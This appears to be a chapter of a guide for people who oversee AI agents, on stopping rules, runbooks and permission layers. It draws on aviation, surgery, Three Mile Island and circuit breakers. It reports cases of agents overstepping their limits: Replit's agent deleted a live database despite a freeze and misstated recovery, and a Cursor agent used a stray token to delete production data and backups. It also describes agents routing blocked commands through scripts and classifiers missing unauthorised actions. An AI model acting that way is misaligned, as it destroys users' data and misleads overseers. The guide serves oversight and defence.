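The weak point is the exception for an aircraft that is "unsafe to fly". After an engine failure, a crew can check the instruments against a simple rule, but they have no similar rule for vibration or a loud bang. Van Es found little guidance on which faults make an aircraft unable to fly. In the later period, 82 percent of the late rejections were unrelated to the engines, although simulator training often uses engine failures. An overseer's rule that forbids deletion "unless the situation is critical" would have the same defect, because a filling disk feels critical at 02:10.

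It is better to describe the exception in terms that people can check than to remove it. OPSGROUP, an aviation information service, cites a 2017 MD-83 accident as a case where the crew was right to reject the takeoff after V1. Van Es recommends moving pilots from open-ended assessment towards "if–then" rules where possible.

In 11 percent of the cases from 1994 on, the crew decided in time, before V1, but did not brake until after it. In an older Qantas simulator study, 17 percent of pilots took more than four seconds to react after the first call. Any threshold therefore has to allow for the delay between reaching it and acting.

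### Checklists in surgical crises

V1 fixes a single decision, but a runbook also has to guide people through several steps in order. The best evidence that written steps help in an emergency comes from surgery. *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery* (Gawande, 2024) describes a randomised trial that Alex Arriaga and colleagues published in 2013. Seventeen operating-room teams from three Boston-area hospitals went through 106 simulated crises, including cardiac arrest, severe bleeding and allergic shock. Each team had checklists for half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the others.

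Reviewers watched the recordings and scored whether the teams had carried out 47 key steps drawn from medical guidelines. Every team did better with the checklists, and overall the teams missed 6 percent of the steps with them and 23 percent without them. After adjustment for factors such as hospital and scenario, the risk of missing a step with a checklist was 0.28 times the risk without one (95 percent interval, 0.18 to 0.42).

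These skilled people had the relevant knowledge, but they forgot steps because such crises are rare for any one clinician and stress makes memory less reliable. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites two other simulations with similar results. In one, set on a surgical ward, a written aid reduced missed steps from 33 to 10 percent.

The trial measured whether teams took the recommended steps, and it involved no real patients. A checklist should lead people to take more of the steps on it, whether or not those steps save lives. Some participants also started with the checklist but put it down mid-crisis, so having one within reach does not guarantee that people will use it.

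### A protocol that didn't save lives

A large trial with real patients gave a less encouraging result. It tested treatment for septic shock, a severe reaction to infection in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. An earlier trial at a single hospital, in 2001, had found that a strict six-hour protocol reduced deaths from 46.5 to 30.5 percent, and international guidelines adopted the protocol. *Management of septic shock* (Cabrera and Pinsky, 2015) reviews the larger trial, ProCESS, which was published in 2014 and covered 1,341 patients at 31 American emergency departments.

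One group of patients received the strict protocol. Doctors inserted a catheter into a large vein and adjusted fluids, drugs and blood transfusions to reach set targets. A second group received a simpler protocol that did not require the catheter. The third received usual care, in which doctors decided everything themselves. Within 60 days, 21.0 percent of the first group, 18.2 percent of the second and 18.9 percent of the third had died in hospital. The risk of death under the two protocols together was 1.04 times the risk under usual care, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.31. The trial therefore can't rule out a modest benefit or harm, but it did not find an improvement close to the original one. *Early goal-directed resuscitation of patients with septic shock* reports that ProCESS and two similar trials enrolled 4,183 patients in total. Cabrera and Pinsky report that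 the other two trials also found no advantage for the strict protocol.

Usual care had improved, which partly explains the result. *Recognizing and managing sepsis* (Yealy, Huang and colleagues, 2015), co-written by two of the trial's investigators, stresses that every group received early diagnosis, early antibiotics and plenty of fluid. Patients in the usual-care group had received an average of 2.1 litres before the trial assigned them to a group. Doctors had already adopted the valuable part of the 2001 protocol, so the written version had little to add. The surgical teams who worked from memory, by contrast, still missed nearly a quarter of the key steps.

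The protocols also differed in content. The surgical checklists reminded people of discrete actions they already accepted as correct. The strict sepsis protocol told doctors how to adjust treatment for six hours, and parts of it turned out to be unnecessary. It did change what they did, since 93.2 percent of its patients received the catheter, compared with 57.9 percent under usual care. If ProCESS had counted completed steps, as the surgical trial did, the protocol might have looked like a success.

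The time available probably matters too, though neither trial tested it. A team facing cardiac arrest has moments to remember what to do, while the sepsis doctors could watch a patient for hours and change the treatment when it wasn't working.

At 02:10 the overseer's situation is closer to the surgical team's, with a rare event, a few minutes to act and simple steps that are easy to forget, such as saving the log. By ten in the morning, when database engineers are working out how to finish the migration, the situation is more like the sepsis ward's, and a detailed script could make them follow its steps instead of responding to what they find. A checklist also helps only if people have identified the emergency correctly, which the operators at Three Mile Island in 1979 had not.

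### A runbook for the migration

The trigger can be a calculated figure, like V1. In the earlier example, customers' new records use 0.05 gigabytes a minute, and the copying brings the total to 2 gigabytes a minute. Suppose the copying starts at 22:00 and the database team can reliably add space by 10:00. Customers' records could need up to 36 gigabytes before then. Allowing one minute for a missed reading and one for the stop to take effect adds 4 gigabytes, so the run should stop when free space falls to 40 gigabytes.

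The disk would reach that point at 02:00 that night. If the stop took a minute, 38 gigabytes would be left, enough to last until about 14:40. The 85 percent limit suggested earlier leaves 40 gigabytes free only if the disk holds about 267 gigabytes, so the overseer should set the trigger in gigabytes rather than as a percentage.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The disk monitor shows 40 GB free or less, or sends no reading for one minute |
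| Automatic stop | A separate program disables the agent's database account, ends its open connections, suspends its process and blocks automatic restarts |
| Other credentials | The same program revokes the agent's remaining keys, including any for the backups |
| Record | It copies the agent's prompts, commands, results and memory to a different disk, where the agent cannot write |
| Night duty | The overseer confirms that free space has stopped falling quickly, and wakes the on-call database engineer if it has not after five minutes |
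| Off limits | Nobody deletes old tables or backups before the restart review |
| Who may restart | The head of the database team or a named deputy, from 09:00 |
| Conditions for restarting | A known cause, enough space for the rest of the copy plus the 40 GB reserve, a successful test restore, matching contents in the finished batches, and a new account with no right to delete old tables |

The separate program stops the agent by acting on the database, so the stop doesn't depend on the agent reading, understanding and obeying a message to finish. The program has to end the account's open connections as well as disable the account, because in many databases disabling an account blocks new logins but leaves existing connections open. If the agent copies each batch as a single transaction, which the database completes entirely or not at all, the database will undo the unfinished batch automatically.

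Advice differs on whether to suspend an agent's process or shut it down. AI Investigations (2026), a small project that publishes a playbook for agent incidents, recommends revoking credentials first and then suspending the process, which preserves its memory as evidence. Securight's *Incident Response for Agents*, another unofficial playbook, describes mechanical shutdown as the only reliable way to contain an agent. Neither recommendation is based on published tests. For the migration, suspension seems reasonable because the agent can't alter the database without an account. If the team isn't sure it has found every credential, it should shut the process down, even though this loses the evidence in memory.

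Securight's warning about automatic restarts applies in either case. Companies often run software that restarts any program that stops unexpectedly, and this software could undo the 02:00 stop within a minute.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises keeping containment reversible, which is a reason to disable the agent's account rather than delete it. The record, like the restore log, belongs where the agent can't change it. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from four allied countries released joint guidance that recommends isolating agents where they can't write to logs (CISA, 2026). Another, simpler reason to save the record elsewhere in this incident is that the database's disk is nearly full.

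AI Investigations also tells responders not to ask the agent for its reasons at first, because the answer can contaminate the record and their memory of events. An overseer can instead check the saved log to see whether the agent compared the tables.

### Why restarting needs stronger evidence

Low free space is enough reason to stop the agent, whatever the cause, but restarting it requires knowing what went wrong and whether it will happen again. Kovrr estimates that containing an agent takes minutes, while finding out what it did beforehand takes much longer. In the migration, the agent may have copied some records twice or started a job nobody has noticed, and restarting would build on those errors.

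The stricter terms for restarting follow even if the team accepts the same risk when it stops a run as when it restarts one. Suppose a needless pause loses 1 unit and letting a faulty run continue loses 100. The run should then stop whenever the chance of a fault is above 1 percent, and should not restart until the chance is below 1 percent. Before the trigger, the team might reasonably have estimated that chance at half a percent. If the team estimates it at 20 percent after the trigger, the checks have to bring it down to 1 percent, which takes evidence about 25 times as likely to appear when the run is sound as when it is faulty.

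A successful test restore may not be enough. In the earlier calculation, a successful restore was 18 times as likely with a good request as with a ruinous one. The same ratio here would lower the chance of a fault to about 1.4 percent. Suppose a comparison of the finished batches passes 95 percent of sound runs and 20 percent of faulty ones. If the two checks fail independently, passing both lowers the chance to about 0.3 percent. But if the old tables were already corrupt and the agent copied the corrupt data into the new ones, both checks might pass, so the runbook also requires a known cause.

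Strict restart terms can also discourage stopping. If a restart takes a week of meetings, an overseer will hesitate to stop a run over a doubtful reading, and may set the trigger so high that it hardly ever takes effect. An automatic stop avoids the hesitation, but not the later pressure to loosen the trigger. Two people should therefore be able to check the restart conditions in a morning. The automatic test restore can start when the run stops, without waiting for a deletion request.

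The overseer who wants the migration finished should not be the one who decides on the restart. CoSAI recommends validating a repaired system's performance, safety and compliance before it returns to service, and these checks are easy to approve without scrutiny when the project is already late. The runbook should also name a deputy, because if the only authorised person is on holiday, somebody will find a way around the rule.

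### Drills and upkeep

A runbook starts to go out of date as soon as the system changes. NIST's earlier guide included detailed instructions for handling incidents, but Nelson and colleagues dropped them because the details now change too often, and vary too much between organisations, to fix in a single publication. A company's own runbook can be more specific, but somebody has to keep it up to date.

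The 40-gigabyte trigger can become outdated without anyone noticing. If the company's business grows and customers' records come to use 0.1 gigabytes a minute, the same stop at 02:00 leaves enough space only until about 08:20, and the disk fills before anyone arrives, even though the trigger and the stop both worked. Crews get a V1 for each takeoff because weight and wind change. The overseer should similarly recalculate the trigger before each migration, preferably with a program that reads the current rate.

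People also forget runbooks. After the aviation industry released a training aid on rejected takeoffs in 1993, the rate of accidents and serious incidents from late rejections fell by about 25 percent. Van Es doubts that the training aid explains the whole drop, since engines, tyres and maintenance may have improved too. A very brief survey of European airline pilots suggested that by 2010 many no longer knew of the aid. Ordinary flying doesn't refresh their memory, because a long-haul pilot rejects a takeoff only about once in 25 years. An overseer who uses a runbook once a year also gets little practice from real incidents.

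Nelson and colleagues recommend exercises to check that procedures are accurate and to train new staff. The easiest to run is a discussion in which people talk through the incident with the runbook open. This can reveal that the named deputy has left or that nobody on the night shift can open the document from a phone. To test whether the stop works, the team needs a live drill on a copy of the database, with an agent running and somebody filling the disk until 40 gigabytes remain. The team can then time the stop and see whether the agent reconnects through a second, unlisted account. If the stop takes four minutes instead of one, the team needs to trigger it with 6 more gigabytes free.

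A drill should continue through the restart. Teams often end the drill once they have contained the problem, so they never discover that the test restore takes nine hours, or that the restart conditions require a report that no program produces.

Gawande's account of introducing the surgical checklists at three sites offers a good model for training. Each site adapted the checklists to its own protocols and emergency numbers, and tested every revision in a tabletop simulation. Staff then faced one simulated crisis without the checklists and another with them, so they could see what they had missed. Participants in the earlier trial came away with practical questions, such as who should read the checklist aloud and when to use it. An overseer can settle when to use a runbook by having the alarm open it, and can run a night drill to find out whether someone who has just woken up can follow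 it.

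## Permission rules that put a commitment into force

The runbook's ban on deleting old tables shouldn't depend on whether someone who has just woken up remembers it. Overseers can turn a decision like this into a permission rule, a stored setting that allows a class of agent actions, blocks it, or sends it to a person to decide. Software applies the rule to every request it covers. Whether the rule also binds the overseer depends on who can change it during the night.

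### Allow, ask and refuse

Claude Code has rules that refuse a command, rules that require approval for it, and rules that allow it. According to Anthropic, the program checks them in that order and applies the first match. An overseer can therefore allow database commands in general but refuse those that delete tables. The same three kinds of rule can also govern things other than commands, such as network access. OpenAI lets its own coding agent, Codex, connect to expected internet addresses, blocks it from others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

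Anthropic explains that users can edit their rules while the agent is working, and that the change applies from the agent's next action. A rule that the overseer writes at 18:00 to block an action restrains the agent all night unless the overseer removes it, and removing it at 02:10 would take only seconds.

A company can take that power away by having an administrator lock the settings. Claude Code lets administrators disable the mode that skips permission checks and make the program ignore every permission rule that users have written themselves. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from defaults, which users can change during a session and which return the next time Codex starts. For an ordinary user, a requirement is a hard commitment and a default is a soft one. Neither binds the administrator, who in a small company is often the overseer.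 In that case, a colleague has to hold the administrator's password overnight for the settings to bind the overseer.

The agent must not be able to edit the rules. Some settings are stored in the project folder, where an agent can normally write and where code downloaded from a stranger may include its own settings. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a safeguard that starts the session with manual approval if a project file sets the mode that skips checks. An overseer who writes their own rule in a script needs similar protection, and the easiest way to get it is to keep the script where the agent can't write.

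### One deletion request, layer by layer

Rules in the agent's program work only on actions they match. If a rule refuses any command containing "drop table", the agent may put the same command in a Python script and ask to run the script. The rule doesn't match that request because the phrase is inside the script. An agent can do this without intending to evade the rule, because its first attempt failed and a script is another ordinary way to do the job. The overseer should therefore repeat the commitment closer to the data.

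| Layer | Setting made in the evening | Effect on the request at 02:10 | Who can change it that night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's program | Refuse commands containing "drop table" | Stops the plain command but not the script | The overseer, unless an administrator has locked it |
| Automated reviewer | Always refuse to delete tables older than the run | Stops the script if the reviewer recognises what it does | The overseer, unless an administrator has locked it |
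| Database account | May fill new tables, may not delete old ones | Stops both | Database administrators |
| Credential | Works only on this database, expires at 06:00 | Keeps the agent away from the backups | Whoever issues credentials |
| Spending limit | $200 for the night | Lets the agent buy disk space instead | Whoever controls the account with the provider |
| Backup store | Locked against deletion | Preserves the records if every other layer fails | Nobody, once the lock is permanent |

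The database account is the most reliable of the layers that prevent the deletion, because the database checks the account's rights whether the command comes from the agent directly, a script or a program the script starts. The agent's reasons make no difference. But denying the right outright would also block deletion after a successful restore, which the more useful rule from the worked calculation allows. To apply that rule, the database team can write a stored procedure, a small program inside the database that checks the restore log and deletes the tables only if the restore succeeded. The agent's account can run the procedure but can't delete the tables any other way.

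Buying disk space would solve the problem at 02:10 without destroying anything, so it makes sense to approve some spending in advance. The limit should cover the night's total, because an agent could overspend through many small purchases if the limit applied only to each one. The provider should also refuse charges above the limit, because many cloud budgets only send a warning, which nobody will read until morning.

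An expiry date limits the harm a forgotten permission can do. If the agent's credential stops working at 06:00, nobody who finds it on a disk six months later can use it. The expiry can also interrupt the migration if it runs late, so the overseer should leave a margin and make sure that an interrupted batch rolls back automatically.

### Two deletions that written instructions didn't prevent

Many people put their commitments in the agent's prompt, where they look like rules but nothing enforces them. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin declared a freeze on all changes while testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted the live database anyway, with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. It told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he restored it by hand.

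The freeze left the agent with access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion should never be possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its tools for undoing changes, and started building a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases enforces the freeze, because an agent that can reach only the development database can't delete the live one, however it interprets its instructions.

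The second case, which took nine seconds, happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a company that sells software to car rental businesses. Its agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for tests. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, an account by the company's founder, Crane, describes what happened. The agent hit a mismatch between credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete volumes. The agent used it to delete the volume that held the live database and its backups.

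The written rule that Crane quotes prohibits destructive commands in git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes the prohibition as covering destructive commands in general. That was surely the rule's purpose, but the quoted wording doesn't mention databases. Overseers can always tighten the wording, but an agent trying to repair an error may still treat a prohibition as one consideration among several.

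Railway recovered the data after Crane published his account. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab also disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token has full powers. Users could limit a token to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and Crane's token covered the whole account. A narrower token might not have protected the data. If it had to manage the live site's web addresses, it needed access to the live environment, and these limits mostly restrict where a token works, not what it can do there.

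Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through its programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to both. An overseer who adds a confirmation step to a control panel should check whether the agent can reach the same function without the panel.

Instructions influence what agents try to do, so they are still worth writing. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents. With neutral instructions and no technical barrier, agents crossed a forbidden boundary in only 4 of 60 runs. Where there was a barrier, it refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. One agent tried seven times to use a destructive function of a simulated calendar service, with every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The barrier refused every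 attempt. These numbers are small, and the study's formal criteria produced no verdict, but the seven refusals show that a barrier can stop an agent that keeps trying. An instruction only makes a deletion less likely, and over thousands of runs an unlikely deletion will eventually happen.

An instruction also does nothing to bind the overseer, who can withdraw it with one message at 02:10.

### Approving a plan

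An overseer can ask the agent for a written plan and approve all of it before work begins, instead of judging each step. The overseer then decides while awake and able to ask questions. If a migration plan ends with "delete the old tables", for example, the overseer can ask what happens if the disk fills up before that step.

People seem more willing to reject an agent's plan than its individual actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because it is too elaborate or leaves out a feature, and doing so wastes little work because the agent has not started. The difference therefore doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger in plans.

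A plan contains many steps as well, and an objection to any one of them is enough to reject it. If users objected to each step with an independent probability of 3 percent, they would reject a plan of n steps with probability

1 − 0.97ⁿ.

For 16 steps this is about 39 percent. Users could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures even if they were no more careful with plans than with single requests. To find out whether plan review is safer, someone would have to plant dangerous steps in plans and count how many users notice them.

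Approving a plan doesn't confine the agent to it either. Agents improvise when a plan fails, and this one asks to delete the tables at 02:10 because the disk has filled faster than the plan assumed. The overseer can turn the approved steps into allow-rules for that run and refuse any other action that would destroy data. The agent can then depart from the plan only in ways that somebody can reverse.

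### Approvals for one exact action

An advance approval is safest when it covers a single action in stated circumstances. For example, at six the overseer could approve one deletion of two named tables. The approval would be valid until 08:00, and only if a particular restore has succeeded and nothing has written to the tables since. As with a delayed deletion, the system checks these conditions again just before it acts, and the approval lapses if any of them is not met.

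The same command can do different things in different projects. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), "make clean" removes temporary files in one project and deletes the source code in another. An approval should therefore cover the contents of the files a command runs as well as its exact text, for example by storing a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The program that executes the command also has to check the command and the files against the approval. *Approval Laundering* (2026) examines how an agent's software can carry out something different from what the user approved, even when the approval was correct.

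Payment systems for agents use the same idea. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, relies on mandates, digitally signed records of what a buyer has authorised. A buyer who is present signs the exact basket and its price. A buyer who will be away signs an intent mandate, which describes what the agent may buy and sets conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry time. The signature lets a seller or bank detect any later change to the terms.

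The overseer of the migration could sign such a mandate for up to 500 gigabytes of storage from the current provider, at no more than $200, valid until morning. The agent could then buy space at 02:10 without waking anyone. But a signature proves only that the signer agreed to the terms, and vague terms leave the decision to the agent. If the mandate covered "whatever the migration needs", the agent might buy a one-year contract for a new database.

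### Allow-rules that cover almost anything

The advance decision programmers make most often is to allow an action, though most discussion of precommitment concerns refusals. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules allowing shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

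Many of these rules have almost no limits. Anthropic says that 5 percent of users allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive, since a Python program can delete files or tables. The announcement doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, and in the second, about 24 percent of all users did.

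An overseer might write a rule that lets an agent run any Python script, to avoid approving the same test program forty times. Because the rule has no expiry date and isn't limited to the test program, months later it also permits a script that deletes the old tables. Nobody decided in advance that this deletion was acceptable. Interpreter rules like this are common because they are the quickest way to end the prompts, but a rule that allowed only the test program, for that session, would have ended them just as well.

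In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions, and Claude Code suspends the broadest allow rules. It restores them when the user changes mode. An overseer who distrusts the classifier may switch to manual approval before a risky job, but if an old rule allows every Python program, the agent can then run a destructive script without any review. Anyone who follows Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand should first delete the broad rules.

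### Automated reviewers and fixed refusals

Classifiers let a company precommit to a standard when it can't list every action in advance. Anthropic's classifier comes with more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, switching off logs, and changes to the agent's own permissions. For most of these rules, it also checks whether the user asked for the action. If the user said to clean up old branches of the code, for example, it must determine whether that covers deleting the copies colleagues use. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

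A fixed refusal avoids this problem because it applies whether or not the user consents. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, including sending a company's code or passwords to outsiders, and companies can add other actions to the list. A user can still get one of these done by leaving auto mode or running the command personally, so the refusal is a soft binding. In OpenAI's system, companies can write part of the reviewer's policy, and according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the administrator's version takes precedence over the user's.

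Some companies combine these layers. In *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro always block commands that delete whole folders and let the classifier judge the rest. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, turns auto mode off and checks every action when working on live infrastructure. The vendor chose these satisfied customers, so their accounts show how people use the rules but not how well the rules work.

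### Why the measured miss rates differ

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, described earlier, favours auto mode, with serious unrequested harm in 2.4 percent of flagged sessions against 6.3 percent under manual approval. The gap held at every level of severity. But sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and the percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose 63 of 1,000 flagged manual sessions contained such harm. If auto mode also produced 63 harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, its share would be 2.4 percent with no reduction in harm. Anthropic gives the percentages but not the counts.

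The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Some of the manual sessions may have had broad allow-rules, in which case the comparison is partly between the classifier and no review.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result from an independent test. Claude Code in auto mode worked through 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The test, AmPermBench, put things the user had authorised the agent to change next to similar things it had to leave alone. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when other people's jobs have nearly the same name. The agent attempted 142 actions that went beyond its authority, and 115 of them (81.0 percent, 95 percent interval 73.8 to 87.4) went ahead.

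The classifier did not review 51 of those 115 actions. Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside the project without review, on the grounds that programmers can undo such edits. In the test, some of these files controlled the stored objects and jobs, and when the usual command was missing, the agent edited the file instead. The classifier missed 64 (70.3 percent) of the 91 unauthorised actions it did review. It also blocked 31.9 percent of the permissible actions it reviewed.

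This rate is compatible with the 17 percent that Anthropic found on 52 real cases and the 11 percent in its experiment with paid testers. The experiment used clearly dangerous commands, and the real cases were ones that somebody had noticed. In AmPermBench, the dangerous command and the safe one may differ only in the name of a job. The classifier doesn't receive the results of the agent's commands, so it often can't identify whose job it is. Anthropic accepts this limitation because attackers can plant instructions in those results. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rate directly with Anthropic's. They tested the April 2026 version with one model, ran each request once, and used another model to judge the actions. A person who checked 50 of those judgments agreed with 44.

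The figures of 6.3 and 2.4 percent depend on how often agents attempt something harmful as well as how often the classifier misses it, so they aren't miss rates. If an agent made one harmful attempt in 3 percent of flagged sessions and the classifier missed 81 percent of those attempts, harm would occur in about 2.4 percent of flagged sessions. A classifier can therefore have a good record in ordinary use and still be poor at the kind of decision the overseer faces, where an agent with permission to delete some tables must not delete others that look similar. More specific instructions may not fix this, since Ji and colleagues found no clear trend between how specific a request was and how many unauthorised actions got through.

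Wu and colleagues tried to supply the missing facts by running each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and showing an automated reviewer what had changed. In one of their tasks, the user asks for a database migration with a command that also deletes three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because it was what the user had requested. Their system blocked it after the trial run showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the agent then made a backup and ran only the migration.

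Wu and colleagues tested Anthropic's auto mode on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool hid a deletion or an overwrite, and 62.7 percent of the tasks ended with damage. Replacing auto mode's classifier with the trial runs reduced this to 6.9 percent. The tests used other companies' models for both the agent and the reviewer, so the 62.7 percent doesn't measure Anthropic's product as people normally use it. A trial run also can't undo effects outside the copy, such as a message to another company's server.

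A trial run at 02:10 would need a second copy of the customer database on a disk that is nearly full. The overseer could instead restore the backup to a separate machine at six in the evening and let the agent rehearse the migration there, which would also test the backup.

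## How precommitments do harm or collapse

A precommitment can fail because it stays in force when it should be lifted, or because the overseer abandons it when it is still needed. On the night of the migration, the automatic stop at 40 gigabytes might cut off the agent while it is repairing a table that customers are using, and nobody could restart the agent before 09:00. Or the overseer might wake at 02:10, remove the rule that protects the old tables, and approve their deletion. Rigid rules have contributed to some well-documented disasters. The harm from abandoned rules is usually less visible, but researchers have counted how often people abandon them.

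### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and one of its reactors began to lose cooling water. An emergency system started automatically and pumped in 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators cut the flow to less than 100. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the flow alone, even with the valve stuck open.

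Training had conditioned the operators to keep the water at a specified level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling system, and they feared that the system would fill up completely. The level in this tank is normally a fair guide to how much water the reactor has. But with a valve open at the top of the tank, the level stayed high while the reactor was losing water, so the operators held back water that the core needed.

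A light in the control room also misled them, because it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed. Water escaped for more than two hours. An overseer could make the same mistake by relying on a restore log that records only that a restore job ran, not whether anyone could read the restored records.

The designers had decided years before the accident that emergency cooling should start automatically, and that decision was right. The operators overrode it because they were following another rule, which they had learned in training. More freedom to override automatic systems would not have saved the core, so the accident is not simply a case for human judgment over rules.

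A harmless incident had already exposed the faulty rule. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators also interfered with the emergency cooling because the pressurizer level was rising. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which made both reactors, warned in a memo that the same event at full power could well damage the fuel. According to the Kemeny Commission, neither the manufacturer nor the regulator told other power companies what operators should do. If the overseer's rule fails during a drill or when little is at stake, everyone who relies on it should be told before the next migration.

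### China's circuit breaker, 2016

A rule can also do harm because people know about it and act before it takes effect. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall, to give investors time to calm down and gather information. American markets adopted them after the crash of October 1987, and China introduced one in January 2016.

BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), from an institute of the Bank of Finland, describes China's rule for halting stock trading. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved by more than 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it moved by more than 7 percent. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell past the first limit, then reached the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening. DW reports that the index reached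 the second limit that day one minute after trading resumed.

The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening. Its spokesman, Deng Ge, denied that the rule was the main reason for the slump but conceded that it had done more harm than good (Fortune, 2016).

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model that explains how a circuit breaker can hasten a fall. Two groups of investors disagree about how fast a stock's payout will grow, and the optimists borrow money to buy more of it. While the market is open, the price is an average of what the two groups think the stock is worth, weighted by their wealth. Trading stops for the rest of the day if the price falls to

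(1 − α)S₀,

where S₀ is the opening price and α is the largest fall the rule permits.

Nobody can sell once the market has closed. An optimist who still holds stock bought with borrowed money could then go bankrupt on further bad news, so the optimists have to pay off their loans before the closure. The price must fall to the pessimists' valuation. Suppose the optimists value the stock at 100 and have 90 percent of the wealth, while the pessimists value it at 85. The price in an open market is about 98, and closing the market lowers it to 85, a fall of about 13 percent without any bad news about the company. If the pessimists have half the wealth, the open-market price is about 92, so the fall is about 8 percent.

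The optimists can see the closure coming, so they start selling before the price reaches the threshold. Their selling makes the price more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold than it would be after the same bad news without the rule. Economists call this the magnet effect. It is negligible when the price is far from the threshold and grows as the price approaches, until closure is almost certain anyway. Chen and colleagues warn that a regulator who uses prices from before the rule to set the threshold will underestimate how often trading will stop.

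Circuit breakers can also help in the model, where a tighter limit makes very large price ranges within a day less likely. In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) find that a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much they trade to share risk and how much they speculate irrationally.

Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes how the researchers tested the model on trades from 2013 to 2020 in futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. As the market came closer to its next circuit breaker, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely. This fits the model, but a market close to its circuit breaker has just fallen a long way, and falling markets tend to be volatile even without circuit breakers.

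Evidence from China is mixed. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of stocks that hit the daily ceiling on their own prices during the collapse. By one measure, the pull of that ceiling, known as the magnet effect, grew six-fold when the index was within 3 percent of the market-wide threshold. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* also describes a magnet effect near the limits, and concludes that the market took longer to find the right price because of the halts. But researchers disagree about whether the effect operated between the 5 and 7 percent limits.

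Hui Chen advises regulators to set circuit-breaker thresholds wide enough to allow for a market's normal swings and to look for direct signs that trading has broken down, since a falling price may only reflect bad news. American circuit breakers halted trading four times in ten days in March 2020, though Chen saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working.

A lock on deletions can cause the same rush. If it starts at 22:00, an engineer who wants to finish may approve several deletions at 21:55 without checking the backups. If the agent's instructions mention the stop at 40 gigabytes, the agent may delete logs as free space falls towards that figure. The overseer can require a successful restore before any deletion, whatever the hour, so that nobody gains by hurrying. They can also leave the 40-gigabyte figure out of the agent's instructions, because a separate program enforces the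 stop.

### Petrov's false alarm, 1983

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre that monitored early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov was supposed to report the warning to his superiors as an attack. Instead, he told them it was a false alarm. No missiles arrived, and investigators later attributed the warning to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

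Petrov had reasons for doubting the alarm that the procedure left out. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he distrusted the new satellite system. Ground radar had not detected anything. He later said he had been far from certain that the alarm was false.

Petrov's correct guess at even odds doesn't prove that duty officers should guess. If he had been wrong, his superiors would have lost several minutes. Passing on the warning would not have launched anything by itself, because his superiors still had to decide what to do and could have consulted the radar.

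Petrov broke a rule to hold back a step towards something irreversible, and for overseers that matters more than the fact that he disobeyed. An overseer who breaks a rule to approve the deletion at 02:10 is taking such a step. Petrov's case therefore supports letting anyone on duty pause an automatic response they distrust, such as a script that deletes old tables whenever the disk is nearly full, but it gives little support to letting them speed one up.

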